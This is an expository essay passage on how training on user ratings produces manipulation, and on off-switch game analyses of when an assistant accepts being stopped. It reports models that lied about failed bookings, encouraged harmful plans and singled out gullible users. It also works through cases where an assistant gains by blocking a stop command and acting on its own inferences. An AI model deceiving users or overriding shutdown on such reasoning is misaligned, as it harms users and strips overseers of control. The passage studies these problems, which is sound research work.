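When developers train a model on thumbs-up ratings, the user's final verdict becomes the reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

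- In one setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
- In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when the user wanted support for them.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. The simulated users enjoyed the experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

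At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users gullible in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. An assistant needs to learn about its users to help them, but here the model used what it learned to identify those it could exploit.

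Two remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data to the training set, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harm in the therapy chats but improved scores on safety tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, even in the most harmful models.

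The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the harmful-advice setting is unrealistic. Most of the evidence therefore concerns what behavior training can produce rather than how often that behavior occurs. The conversations were only one or two turns long, except in exploratory runs of up to ten turns. Harm didn't increase much in those longer runs, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

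A deployed system provided a milder example. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said its changes had weakened the main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Without a controlled experiment, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings.

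Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe cases involved distorted beliefs, and these occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In separate data from users who submitted ratings, conversations flagged as moderate or severe got more thumbs-up than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the response with more potential for harm.

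High ratings alone don't prove manipulation, because some people may want to hand over decisions. Stronger evidence comes from users who sent messages the assistant had written for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me", because their rating at the time and their later judgement can't both be right about θ.

Measuring influence therefore takes more than ratings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and actions change. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains user simulators for agents to practice with, cautions that higher rewards in simulation don't guarantee that users benefit, especially in persuasion tasks.

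### A command to stop is a reply

The correlation between replies and θ also gives the assistant a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it has finished the report and is considering emailing it to the board. Sending it is worth U = 5 if the user wants that (probability 0.7) and −8 if they don't. The assistant can send the report, drop the idea, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait for the user to approve or stop it.

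Sending immediately is worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.1. A rational user who knows U would stop the assistant exactly when U is negative, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. In general, deferring to such a user gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

here 2.4 points. This is the value of information of the user's decision, so it is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

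*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot leaves the switch alone because it treats being switched off as evidence that its plan was bad. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth only a fraction of the plan's expected utility, E[U], and the robot would do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off.

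Real users make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 8 = 2.32, still more than 1.1. The assistant should wait as long as the error rate is below about 41%. That tolerance shrinks quickly as the assistant becomes more confident:

| Probability that the user wants it sent | Best without waiting | Wait, user never errs | Wait, user errs 20% of the time |
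|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 2.32 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.44 |
| 0.99 | 4.87 | 4.95 | 3.94 |

In the last two rows, an assistant that expects errors sends the report without waiting. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

For a normally distributed belief about U with mean μ and variance σ², they show that deferring gains

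σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is the slope of π. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision responds to U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled its best guess at random.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate U. The paper finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, though the table shows that it isn't sufficient.

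Developers can't fix this by making the assistant less certain than its evidence justifies. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Suppose the assistant could find out what the user wants by reading their old emails, as long as nobody stopped it first. It would then do better to block the stop command, read the emails and decide for itself. It would send the report only when that was right and earn 3.5, compared with 2.32 for obeying a user who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U.

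Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. An AI system that expects to learn our preferences by observing us has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can act on what it learns later. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer, even if it is still uncertain, because it will average over the remaining uncertainty and act on the mean reward.

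In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that infers a person's preferences from their imperfect orders. The robot gradually obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. It satisfied the person's preferences better than a robot that always obeyed.

That suggests a reply to the objection. If the prior gives the true θ some probability and the reply model is right, an assistant that overrides a stop command usually has good reason to think the command was a mistake, and the person gains on average from its disobedience. On this view, the real problem is a wrong model, because that is what makes disobedience dangerous.

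The reply is sound within its limits, but people want an off switch mainly for when the model is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would accept advice on colour, but because it rates paperclips of any colour as good, it would treat an order to stop making them as an error.

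*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a smaller failure. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error and believes the value is 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, the action is worth −50, but the faulty robot expects 54. It ignores the order to stop because no belief about θ makes stopping look better. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the robots can gain in all the other cases.

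If the robot is instead hard-coded to obey the stop command, a careful person can earn 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations where the command works if it can. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove or bypass it.

A robot can sometimes detect that its model is wrong. Milli and colleagues found that a robot missing some features people care about obeyed too little, while one with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary. Their robot, which acts on the best-fitting θ, should nearly always agree with a person's first order. So they had it obey ten orders and check, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been the first. If it would often have chosen differently, it kept obeying. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell a good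 action from a bad one. It predicts every order perfectly and passes this kind of test, but then always takes the bad action.

Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off. People keep meeting new situations, so an assistant that recognizes its uncertainty will often have something left to ask, and developers can use that time to improve its model of people. This supports uncertainty as a temporary protection, but gives little reassurance about a system that becomes confident too early.

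Users may also want the assistant to wait for permission regardless of how the report turns out. In the last row of the table, a 1-point penalty for acting without permission would be enough to make the assistant wait. This reason for deferring remains as the posterior narrows, but the reward model has to include it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can guarantee five standard conditions for accepting shutdown across a class of tasks in which the agent can also tamper with its rewards. It instead proposes separate safety rewards that take absolute priority over the task. The proof counts tampered rewards as real ones, which an assistant that judges outcomes by θ wouldn't do. Still, the proposed ranking has an advantage over relying on uncertainty about θ, because obeying a stop command no longer depends on how confident the assistant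 is about the task.
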